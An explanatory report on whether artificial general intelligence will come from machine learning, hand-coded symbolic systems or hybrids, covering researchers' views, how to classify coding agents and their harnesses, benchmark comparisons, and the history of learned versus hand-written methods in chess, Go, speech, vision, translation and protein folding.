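# Will artificial general intelligence be built by machine learning, by hand-coding, or by a mixture?

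## The question and the possible routes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Definitions vary, and some researchers prefer the term "human-level AI", but most have in mind one system that could write software, argue a legal case and learn an unfamiliar office job. Researchers disagree about when anyone will build such a system, and about whether its builders will train it on data, write its knowledge and procedures by hand, or do some of each.

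### How a machine comes to answer a question

When someone asks a smart speaker, "Will it rain tomorrow?", the device has to turn the sound into words, work out what the person is asking, and reply.

In a fully hand-coded version, people supply every step. Phoneticians describe which frequencies are strong in each vowel and how long the burst of a "t" lasts, and programmers turn those descriptions into tests on the signal. A pronouncing dictionary maps strings of sounds to words. A grammar rule matches "will it" followed by a kind of weather and a day, then fills in a form with the request (forecast), the weather (rain) and the day (tomorrow). A last rule looks up the forecast and inserts the result into a ready-made sentence. This style is called symbolic AI because the program stores its knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them by stated rules. An engineer can often find the rule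 behind an error, but errors are common. "Do I need an umbrella?" contains no weather word, so somebody has to write another rule for it, and then another for speech that is mumbled over background noise.

A neural network starts with no rules about vowels at all. It is a long calculation arranged in layers. The sound enters as a list of numbers; each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output on; the last layer gives a probability for each possible word. The weights start out random, and so the first transcripts are rubbish. Engineers then run recordings through the network for which they already have correct transcripts, and compute a single number for how wrong the output was. Calculus gives the slope of that error for every weight, that is, whether nudging the weight up would make the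 error larger or smaller. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that helps:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

This procedure is called gradient descent. After enough repetitions, the network can transcribe voices that were not in the recordings, although nobody wrote a rule for "t" or can find one just by looking at the weights. Machine learning means making a system by fitting its internal numbers to data or reward. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and it is what people usually mean by modern machine learning.

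The reply can come from a network too. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. If the text so far is a question, a likely continuation is an answer. The model can't forecast the weather by predicting likely text, so the ordinary software around it, called its harness, has to let it fetch a forecast. Developers usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The score may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

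Engineers can also combine the methods. If a network transcribes the question and hand-written rules interpret it and fetch the forecast, the device is a hybrid, since neither part could do the job alone. Hybrids of a neural network and an explicit symbolic component are also called neurosymbolic systems. A cognitive architecture is a more ambitious design, with a fixed arrangement of memories and decision procedures that its designers hope will work for any task. In the kitchen device, a short-term memory might hold the goal "give a forecast", and a long-term memory might hold several thousand rules, such as "if the goal is a forecast and the town is unknown, ask for the town". A repeating cycle would pick which rule to apply next.

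### Four positions

The boldest view about today's methods, held by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is that they are enough to reach artificial general intelligence, given more computing power, more data and larger models. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he traced this view to his 2017 memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued there that clever new techniques matter very little and a few inputs matter a lot: raw computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that stays useful however far it is pushed. The other items on his list concerned keeping the arithmetic stable. He said the current recipe, text prediction followed by reinforcement learning, fits the memo because both stages improve in a regular way as training grows. He put the chance of reaching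 what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Apart from wars and other general upheavals, his remaining doubt concerned work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. Anthropic sells these models, which is a reason for some caution about his estimate.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks this recipe will not produce AGI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at a startup, AMI. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). He repeated the argument in Seoul the following month. He conceded that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics, because those fields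 involve predictable sequences, but said that most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict than language. According to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the Seoul remarks, he also said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere.

LeCun makes a more quantitative version of the argument in a podcast interview reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. A typical LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person reading twelve hours a day some 400,000 years to get through. He says a four-year-old has taken in more raw data than that through sight and touch. The comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because much of what the eye receives repeats from one moment to the next, but it does support the narrower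 point that text is a small and peculiar sample of the world.

LeCun instead proposes the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which builds an internal representation of its surroundings and predicts how that will change, whereas an LLM predicts the next word. JEPA is still a neural network, and training sets its weights, so LeCun belongs with those who expect AGI to come from machine learning by substantially new methods. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, may belong there as well. Patel put a version of Sutton's objection to Amodei, while warning that Sutton might word it differently. In this version, a system with the real core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn to use Excel, so the laboratories are scaling the wrong thing.

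The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who advocates a hybrid approach, has argued for decades that neural networks are good at perception and association but unreliable at applying a rule to every case it covers, and that a general system will need explicit symbols as well as a neural network. On this view, more training of the same kind makes the errors rarer but doesn't remove their cause.

The hand-coded position has the fewest defenders now. The purest example is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic. He hoped that a program with enough common sense could learn the rest by reading. John Laird and his collaborators have worked since the 1980s on Soar, a cognitive architecture that is less purely hand-coded because it acquires some of its rules from its own problem solving.

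People often confuse the claim that scaling current methods is enough with the claim that the first AGI will be a learned system of some kind. Amodei accepts both. LeCun rejects the first, but the success of his programme would prove the second. So the headlines in which he calls LLMs a dead end are not evidence for hand-coding, or even for hybrids. Somebody who gives a 30% probability to scaled-up current methods and 40% to new learning methods should give 70% to a mainly learned AGI. A learned AGI can't be less likely than a scaled-up one, because a scaled-up one would itself be learned.

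### Prosaic AGI

Paul Christiano works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. In November 2016, before OpenAI's first GPT model, he gave the name "prosaic AGI" to AGI that can replicate human behaviour but involves no qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Its builders would take known techniques, add much more computation and adjust the details until the system worked. Christiano guessed that most of the training would use reinforcement learning.

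He put the probability of this above 10%, because over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required someone to understand how to think. He argued that even a chance of that size justified making prosaic AGI the largest focus of alignment research.

Part of the case was that waiting would not help. If prosaic AGI can be built without new insight into intelligence, its builders will not gain that insight by building it, and they will finish knowing little more about how to align it than they did at the start. Christiano thought they knew very little about alignment to begin with. Reinforcement learning could produce a system that scores highly on something easy to measure, such as a company's profit, but nobody had worked out how to make it serve wishes that are hard to measure.

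Not knowing the final design was also no reason to delay alignment work. Suppose there are several candidate designs, and alignment work is useless unless it targets the right one. Researchers can still work on the most likely design. If that design has probability p of being the right one, their work is useful with probability p, so knowing the answer in advance would have made them at most 1/p times as effective. If p is one in four, that is a factor of four. Christiano thought the real penalty was smaller, because most alignment proposals depended only weakly on the details of the design.

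He added that an AGI that did need new ideas would probably still use many of the same techniques as a prosaic one, and so would bring the same difficulties. He also thought prosaic AGI was most likely if AGI came soon, which was when early work would matter most. He guessed that an hour of alignment research might be worth ten times as much if AGI arrived within fifteen years as it would be if AGI arrived later.

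The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had studied AI risk for longer than almost anyone, wanted a deeper theory of intelligence first. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, wrote that an AGI built on principles similar to those of existing systems "would still be too opaque to align in practice". MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimization that could replace gradient descent and be transparent from the start. Soares also ruled out old-fashioned symbolic AI, so this was not a return to hand-coding. He admitted that the new algorithms would not be able to recognize cats in pictures any time soon.

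MIRI's insistence on new insight was mainly a claim about what a *safe* AGI would take, not a forecast that machine learning would fall short of AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, did express doubt around the same time that machine learning would reach AGI. But Soares thought people might well reach it by brute search without understanding it, because evolution had produced human intelligence that way. That precedent worried him because evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans came out wanting ice cream and inventing birth control.

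This disagreement came from different hunches about what thinking is like. Researchers at MIRI hoped that general reasoning would turn out to have a clean core, as game-playing has minimax, the procedure that picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who knows minimax can explain why a chess program using it moved its rook. Christiano suspected that good reasoning might be as messy as biology. He also distrusted any confident claim that aligning prosaic AGI was impossible, since such a claim has to rule out every solution anyone might find. If alignment were impossible, he thought, the world needed to know early, because the only remaining protection would be an agreement among developers to hold back from building it.

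Ten years later, Christiano's 10% estimate looks cautious. The recipe Amodei describes is close to the one Christiano had in mind, except that training models to predict text now achieves much of what he expected from reinforcement learning. Amodei and LeCun disagree about whether this recipe is enough to reach artificial general intelligence.

### What depends on the answer

A good deal of safety research assumes that the AI will have a training stage. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), for example, proposes learning a reward function from users' feedback and then using reinforcement learning to train an agent to earn that reward. For the kitchen speaker, people would rate its replies, a second network would learn to predict the ratings, and further training would push the speaker towards replies with high predicted ratings. A hand-coded system has no training stage at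 which to do this, but a JEPA-style system has weights to train, so more of the method might apply to it. The route matters a lot to the field, since prosaic alignment is the most popular approach in alignment research, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*

The route also affects how well people could understand the finished system. Hand-coded rules are easier to read than learned weights, but a system of a few million interacting rules can also be too complex for a person to understand.

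The answer also matters to governments. If AGI needs computation on the scale Amodei has in mind, it needs vast numbers of specialised chips in very large buildings, and officials can count chips and inspect buildings. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that they should not rely on this. He expects someone to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that uses computing power far more efficiently than LLMs do, and he cites the human brain as proof that this is possible. A far more powerful kind of AI could then appear suddenly, before the world had prepared for it. A rule that applied only above some threshold of training computation might not cover the project that built it. The brain's example does not show that anyone is close to finding the method. Still, the system Byrnes fears could be a learned one, so even a government that felt sure AGI would come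 from machine learning would not know whether monitoring data centres was enough.

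## What it means for a system to be mainly learned or mainly hand-coded

Commercial AI systems generally combine trained networks with software that people designed. A forecast that the first AGI will be "mainly" learned therefore needs a way to decide which part matters more.

Coding agents are hard to classify as mainly learned or mainly hand-coded. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software, puts an LLM in a harness that lets it read files, run commands and look at the results until the job is done. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the harness's code, about half a million lines, in a March 2026 update. Claude Code could be called mainly hand-coded because the harness is so large, or mainly learned because the LLM works out how to fix a bug.

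### Four tests

The crudest way to judge whether a system is mainly learned or mainly hand-coded is to compare the sizes of the two parts. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Claude Code with several models in place of Anthropic's own, including Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters. They stored each parameter in two bytes, so the learned part took up 54 gigabytes. Half a million lines of code, at forty characters a line, take up 20 megabytes, or about 1/2,700 as much. But parameters and lines of code aren't comparable units, and one line can impose a rule on everything the model does. Leaving out the parameters also reverses the result. A blog post by finisky, *Claude Code*, gives the split as 1.6% AI decision logic and 98.4% deterministic infrastructure, but these are shares of the source code, which doesn't include the model.

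A better guide is whether the system gained its decisive knowledge through training or somebody wrote that knowledge down for the machine to apply. The distinction has to depend on how the knowledge got in, because most of an LLM's knowledge of chemistry also began as text that people wrote. Cyc's engineers entered facts in formal logic, and the program applied them as written. An LLM learns from textbooks written for students and millions of other documents, which gradient descent turns into weights that nobody chose.

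This test also identifies code that no human wrote. Willison (2025) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that over thirty days he added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, and that Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.5, wrote every line. Cherny presumably decided what much of that code should do, so some of the knowledge in it is his, but "hand-coded" still describes it poorly.

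The removal test measures how much ability a system loses without a given part. Replacing the part with the simplest substitute that lets the rest run works better than removing it outright, because outright removal can make each part appear responsible for all of the system's ability. In Claude Code, for example, the model can't open a file without the harness, and the harness can't fix anything without the model.

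The last test is which part of the system controls what happens next. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Dive into Claude Code* that the program's core is a simple loop that calls the model, runs the tools it requests and repeats. The model therefore chooses the next step, but the harness can block it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the permission checks, approvals and logging around the model as deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same inputs and settings. This slightly oversimplifies the permission system, in which Liu and colleagues also found a machine-learned classifier.

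The table applies the four tests to five systems. An expert system is a program that answers questions in a field such as medicine by applying a large set of if-then rules.

| System | Size | Origin | Removal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | Learned | Learned | Learned: nothing works without the weights | Learned |
| LLM calling a calculator | Learned | Learned, apart from the arithmetic | Learned: without the calculator it loses some long sums | Learned: the model decides when to calculate |
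| Coding agent with its harness | Learned if weights count, hand-coded if only source code does | Mostly learned | Mostly learned: a very plain harness often does as well | Shared: the model picks a step and the harness can block it |
| Rule base with a neural speech front end | Probably learned | Hand-coded | Hand-coded if users can type, otherwise both | Hand-coded |
| Expert system whose every rule an LLM wrote | Explicit rules | Learned | Explicit rules: the LLM can go once it has finished | Explicit rules |

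The tests give the same result for the LLM alone and nearly the same result for the calculator. They give different results for the rule base because a speech network might have 100 million weights, while 5,000 rules produce all the answers. If users can only speak, the system is useless without the network, but any other transcriber, including a human typist, could replace it, and the rules have no comparable substitute.

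The LLM-written expert system is the hardest case to classify. Once the rules are written, the program runs without the LLM, so it operates as traditional symbolic AI, but its knowledge came from a training run. The form of the rules matters most for inspecting the system. Their origin matters more for forecasting how AGI will be built, because the builders would have needed a very capable learned model first.

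### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the player uses with a human baseline. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

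The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which is much the same for every company's model. It shows the model the state of the game, accepts an action, and lets the model select notes to carry forward. It doesn't provide code execution by default, according to ARC Prize's testing policy. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses conversations that grow too long.

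OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why these features matter. The official harness then threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out again what it had been trying to do. With both features on, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%.

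Neither feature contains facts about the games. The Provider Adapter mainly preserves the model's own thinking, so most of the extra ability comes from learning, though people designed the method of storing that thinking.

How much of the 99.9 points belongs to each part? One standard answer is to add the parts in both possible orders and average what each contributes. This is the Shapley value from game theory, and it needs a score for each part alone. Suppose the Standard result is the model alone, and the harness alone scores zero. If the model comes first, it brings 62.7 points and the harness adds the other 37.2. If the harness comes first, it brings nothing and the model adds all 99.9. The averages are:

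model's credit = (62.7 + 99.9) / 2 = 81.3 points

harness's credit = (37.2 + 0) / 2 = 18.6 points

Both assumptions are rough. The Standard harness still presents the game, passes on the moves and keeps notes. A model with no harness could not make a move, and if its score alone were zero, the same arithmetic would credit each part with about 50 points. The zero for the harness is also a guess, since a program that pressed buttons at random might clear an occasional easy level. With that zero, this method can never give the harness more than half the credit, however much it helps.

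The two headline scores also come from different settings. Astra reached 62.7% at its maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at the "high" setting, two steps lower. With maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, which gives almost the same split. At low effort they are 17.5% and 98.0%, and the harness's credit rises to about 40 points. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each setting, so some of this may be noise. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness removes something Astra has learned to rely on. A model trained to manage with notes might have lost less.

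TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The gap is striking, but the headline goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features in OpenAI's July test and reached only 38.3%. That test used a different set of games, so the comparison is loose, but good memory plainly doesn't let every model win the games.

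Some harnesses do contain the answers. The Decoder reports that in one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the ability in the first game came from the people who wrote the harness. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than the designers'.

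Astra can also write this kind of code for itself. ARC Prize watched it build board parsers, search algorithms and planners for each game in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path and later added others for combat and moving patrols. A programmer from the 1970s would have recognised these programs as symbolic AI, although no person wrote them.

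### Are coding agents hybrids?

Gary Marcus thinks Claude Code is clearly neurosymbolic. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to what he calls the kernel, a 3,167-line file in the leaked source that is largely one big if-then conditional, with 486 branch points and twelve levels of nesting. He concluded that Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. In a post on X reproduced by traeai, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. He also holds that symbolic AI does an important part of the work whenever a model calls code. By that standard, the LLM with a calculator is also a hybrid.

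Engineers who work on harnesses tend to describe them more modestly. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding harnesses for *Harness Engineering* and concluded that the model supplies the intelligence and the harness turns it into work. Cherny calls all the code outside the model "scaffolding", according to ayushjj's podcast notes in *All insights*. He said that his team could work to extend what a model does by perhaps 10 to 20%, or wait for the next model. In a transcript from Versolexis, he also said that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier. Cherny works for the company that sells the model, and Marcus has argued for hybrids for 25 years, so neither is neutral. A commenter on Marcus's essay doubted that the mixture was new, because OpenAI had used simple string matching to catch unwanted text from GPT-3. The commenter saw the symbolic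 parts of Claude Code largely as a filter for the model's mistakes.

Liu and Han ran something close to the removal test. They gave the same models the same software repair tasks in Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, a harness whose core is about 100 lines long. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and requests from open-source projects, with automatic tests for each fix. Across four models and nearly 450 tasks, the two harnesses differed by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed about as many results as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model had a much larger effect. In Claude Code, the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 or 11 of the 45, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37.

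If the half-million lines were what made Claude Code good at repairing software, replacing them with 100 should have lowered its score by more than a fifth of a point. The result counts against Marcus's argument from the kernel and the line count, but much less against his point about calling code. The tiny harness still gives the model a command line, and with it compilers, search tools and test programs, all classical software. An agent that could never run its code would surely do worse. Liu and Han's scores also leave out much of what a big harness is for, such as stopping the model from deleting the wrong files.

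Even among ordinary harnesses, the choice can have a large effect on a particular model's score. OpenCode, the third harness in the experiment, scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B. Some of that model's replies hit the length limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue them. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

Wider comparisons seem to disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that harnesses produced 7.8 times as much variance as models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Shi and colleagues included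 both leading models and very small ones, while the models in the second study were close in ability, since swapping them within a harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. The measured importance of each therefore depends on how unequal the chosen models and harnesses are.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) separates the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, the effect of particular pairings of the two, and the variation between repeated runs. Its "harness share" combines the effects of the harness and the pairings. This is a reasonable measure of how much the choice of harness matters, but it doesn't measure the share of the intelligence that people wrote by hand.

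### Human choices inside a learned system

Even an LLM alone depends on many human decisions, including the design of its network, which can build in assumptions about the data. For example, a convolutional network, long the standard design for recognising images, applies the same small group of weights at every position in a picture, so its designers have assumed that an edge in the corner is the same sort of thing as an edge in the middle. Engineers also choose a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into pieces before an LLM reads it. A common method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. The data determine most of the resulting vocabulary, but an engineer can add a rule that cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, which can affect the model's arithmetic.

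Reward functions are often plain code. For chess, a programmer might give 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which defines success but not how to play. If the programmer also gives nine points for taking a queen, five for a rook and a bonus for holding the centre, the reward contains some human knowledge of chess, and training will push the system to follow it.

A human design choice counts as hand-coding if it contains part of the answer to a particular task. If every human choice counted, no system would be learned. A practical test is how much someone would have to rewrite for a new task. Word prediction as a training objective is not hand-coding by this test, because it is the same for law and for cookery. The convolutional design builds in an assumption about images in general, but not about particular objects such as cats. Thousands of reward functions, each written for one office task,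 would be harder to classify, though the model would still have to learn how to do the tasks.

Instructions in the harness are closer to hand-coding, even when they are in English. A coding agent's system prompt, the text the model receives before every job, can include an instruction to run the tests before finishing. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* says that Cherny's team cut most of this text when Opus 5 no longer needed it. At each model release, the team deletes the prompt, sees where the model fails, and puts back only the lines that fix a failure. If this newsletter's account is right, the deleted instructions were hand-coded knowledge that a better-trained model made redundant.

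### A working definition

From here on, this report classifies a system by where the knowledge in its essential parts came from. A part is essential if removing it, or replacing it with a simple substitute, would greatly reduce the system's general ability. A system is mainly learned if most of that knowledge came from training, and rules that a trained model wrote out count as learned. It is mainly hand-coded if people wrote most of the knowledge down. It is a hybrid if it needs both a neural network and an explicit symbolic component that people designed to do part of its reasoning. Tools that a person would also need for the same job, such as a notebook, a calculator or a compiler, don't make a system a hybrid.

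The relative size of the learned and hand-coded parts is irrelevant to whether a system is mainly learned or mainly hand-coded. Which part controls the system matters for oversight, but it is a poor guide to how the system's ability arose, because a five-line hand-coded loop can formally control a network that does all the reasoning.

By this definition, the LLM with a calculator and the LLM-written expert system are both mainly learned, even though the expert system runs on symbols. The rule base with a speech front end is mainly hand-coded. Today's coding agents are mainly learned, because a model with a minimal harness can repair software about as well as it can with an elaborate one. That would change if the best agents came to depend on a large body of hand-written reasoning procedures that no short program could replace.

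Marcus would define the boundary differently, and forecasting questions, such as the one on Metaculus, have their own wording. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same system but classify it differently. If both expect AGI to be a stronger successor to GPT-6 Astra, running in a harness with good memory and a command line, one who follows Marcus would record it as a hybrid and the other as machine learning.

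## What happened when learned and hand-coded systems competed

Researchers have built learned and hand-coded systems for the same tasks since the 1950s, and have often compared the results. Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known interpretation of those results. He concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin.

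### Sutton's argument

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers have massively more of it within slightly longer than a typical research project.
2. Two kinds of general method, search and learning, keep improving as computation grows. Search means trying out many moves or solutions and comparing the results.
3. Human knowledge built into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the knowledge can even get in the way.

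Sutton's argument implies that people who scale up search and learning eventually overtake people who hand-code what they know. He doesn't forecast how AGI will arrive, but his argument extends easily to it. He calls the contents of minds endlessly complex and wants builders to put in only the methods that can discover them.

He argues that built-in knowledge becomes a burden because writing it down takes time away from scaling, and because it complicates a method in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

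Growth in computing power could quickly erase the advantage of hand-coded knowledge. Suppose that knowledge is worth a tenfold increase in computing power, or about 3.3 doublings. If the same money buys twice the computation every two years, a rival without the knowledge catches up in 6.6 years. AI100's *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, a 2021 chapter from a hundred-year study of AI based at Stanford, cites an OpenAI estimate that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. At that pace, the advantage would last less than a year. These calculations hold only if the rival's method can use the extra computation and the knowledge is worth no more than a fixed multiple of it.

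### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on custom chips. Sutton counts this as a victory for search over programs that imitated human understanding of chess, and recalls that many chess researchers were bad losers.

Yet Deep Blue contained a lot of chess knowledge. When its search stopped at a position, Deep Blue scored that position using a formula with about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. People designed the formula, and grandmasters prepared the openings. Sutton himself says learning didn't play a big role. By the working definition in the previous section, Deep Blue was mainly hand-coded, so its victory, one of Sutton's best examples of a general method winning, was not a win for machine learning.

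Search can still beat a neural network at some jobs. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compared two ways of writing small programs that control characters in a game. Plain search through possible programs, running on one laptop without an LLM, did substantially better than a coding agent using GPT-5.5. The search tested far more programs, while the agent often settled early on a narrow strategy.

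Machine learning took over much of computer chess two decades after Deep Blue. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with only the rules of chess, played millions of games against itself and trained a neural network on them. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, according to results published in 2018. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

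People still wrote AlphaZero's tree search. As it explores a line of play, the search picks the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × network's rating of the move × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

The average favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. The constant c sets the balance between these two parts. After many such explorations, the program plays a move it has visited often. During training, the network learns to predict how the search divides its visits among the moves.

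DeepMind measured how much search adds during play in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor. The full program was rated 5,185 Elo, and the network choosing moves without search was rated 3,055. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one, so the network alone would have had practically no chance against the full program.

Stockfish's developers responded by adopting part of AlphaZero's approach. In September 2020 they added a small neural network for scoring positions, fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Its early training data came partly from Stockfish's own hand-written scoring formula, which they removed in 2024. Stockfish still searches with dozens of hand-written rules for skipping unpromising moves. In the main computer championship, it has usually finished ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The best chess program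 is therefore a hybrid, though learning has replaced nearly all of what a chess player would call its chess knowledge.

Go provides a cleaner test of whether human knowledge hurts performance. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 had learned first from millions of positions in human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and beat that version 100–0 after three days of training. It also had a better network design, so the score alone is weak evidence that learning from human games hurts. For comparison, DeepMind trained the same design on human games, and that copy predicted human moves better but played Go worse.

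Hand-coded knowledge still reduces the computation a learning system needs. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, restored some Go knowledge, such as a marker for stones caught in a common capturing sequence called a ladder. It surpassed a strong open-source copy of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computation, though much of the reduction came from general improvements to training.

### Speech, images, translation and proteins

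Sutton's account of speech recognition begins with a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. He says some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. But Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon University entry that came closest to DARPA's goals, combined extensive search with human knowledge. It handled a vocabulary of about 1,000 words by searching a large network of possible sentences, using grammar and pronunciations that people had written.

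Statistical models then dominated speech recognition for decades. In 2011 Microsoft researchers put a deep neural network into one, and the share of words it got wrong in recorded telephone conversations fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both systems learned from data, so this compared an older kind of machine learning with a newer one. The improved recogniser still relied on a hand-written pronunciation dictionary. Many later recognisers go straight from sound to text without one, though engineers usually still convert the sound into a chart of frequencies first.

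The turning point for computer vision was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on two graphics cards, missed 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up missed 26.2%. The runner-up also learned to classify, but from image features that people had designed. AlexNet learned its own features, though its convolutional design built in the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in a picture.

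In 2020 Google researchers mostly dropped that assumption too. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images, but better when first trained on 300 million. This result fits Sutton's third premise unusually well, because the built-in assumption helped when there was little data and became unnecessary when there was more. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* also cites a review of twenty years of papers from a leading vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. That is weaker evidence, because what researchers choose to publish can follow fashion.

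Machine translation began with dictionaries and grammar rules. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a system that translated selected Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. Google used the largely rule-based Systran for many languages until 2007, when it changed to its own statistical system, which learned from existing human translations. In 2016 Google switched to a neural network and reported that errors fell by about 60% on average, according to human raters. Engineers still hand-coded a penalty for leaving out parts of the source sentence and a correction to stop the network from favouring short translations.

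Machine learning competed with hand-coded scientific knowledge at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Older programs combined physical formulas for the forces between atoms with fragments of known structures. At the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test held every two years, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

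AlphaFold 2 had more scientific knowledge built into it than most of the other winners. It began by looking up related proteins in databases, and part of its network was designed around the rule that the distances among three points must form a possible triangle. A conventional physics program tidied the final structure, though this barely changed the accuracy. DeepMind removed several of these parts in AlphaFold 3 (2024).

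### Where written knowledge won

In the early decades, hand-coded knowledge had the advantage. According to AI100, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to build general-purpose problem solvers in the 1960s and 1970s, and the expert systems of the 1980s easily surpassed such methods by using specialised knowledge. An earlier example is MYCIN, a program of several hundred rules about infections. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists who didn't know which treatment plans came from the program rated 65% of MYCIN's plans as acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty doctors.

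Sutton's premises allow for this. Written knowledge helped while computation was scarce, and then expert systems levelled off, partly because their rules were expensive to maintain. But Sutton doesn't say how long "the long run" is, and anyone who had applied his lesson in 1980 would have backed the less successful approach for a decade or more.

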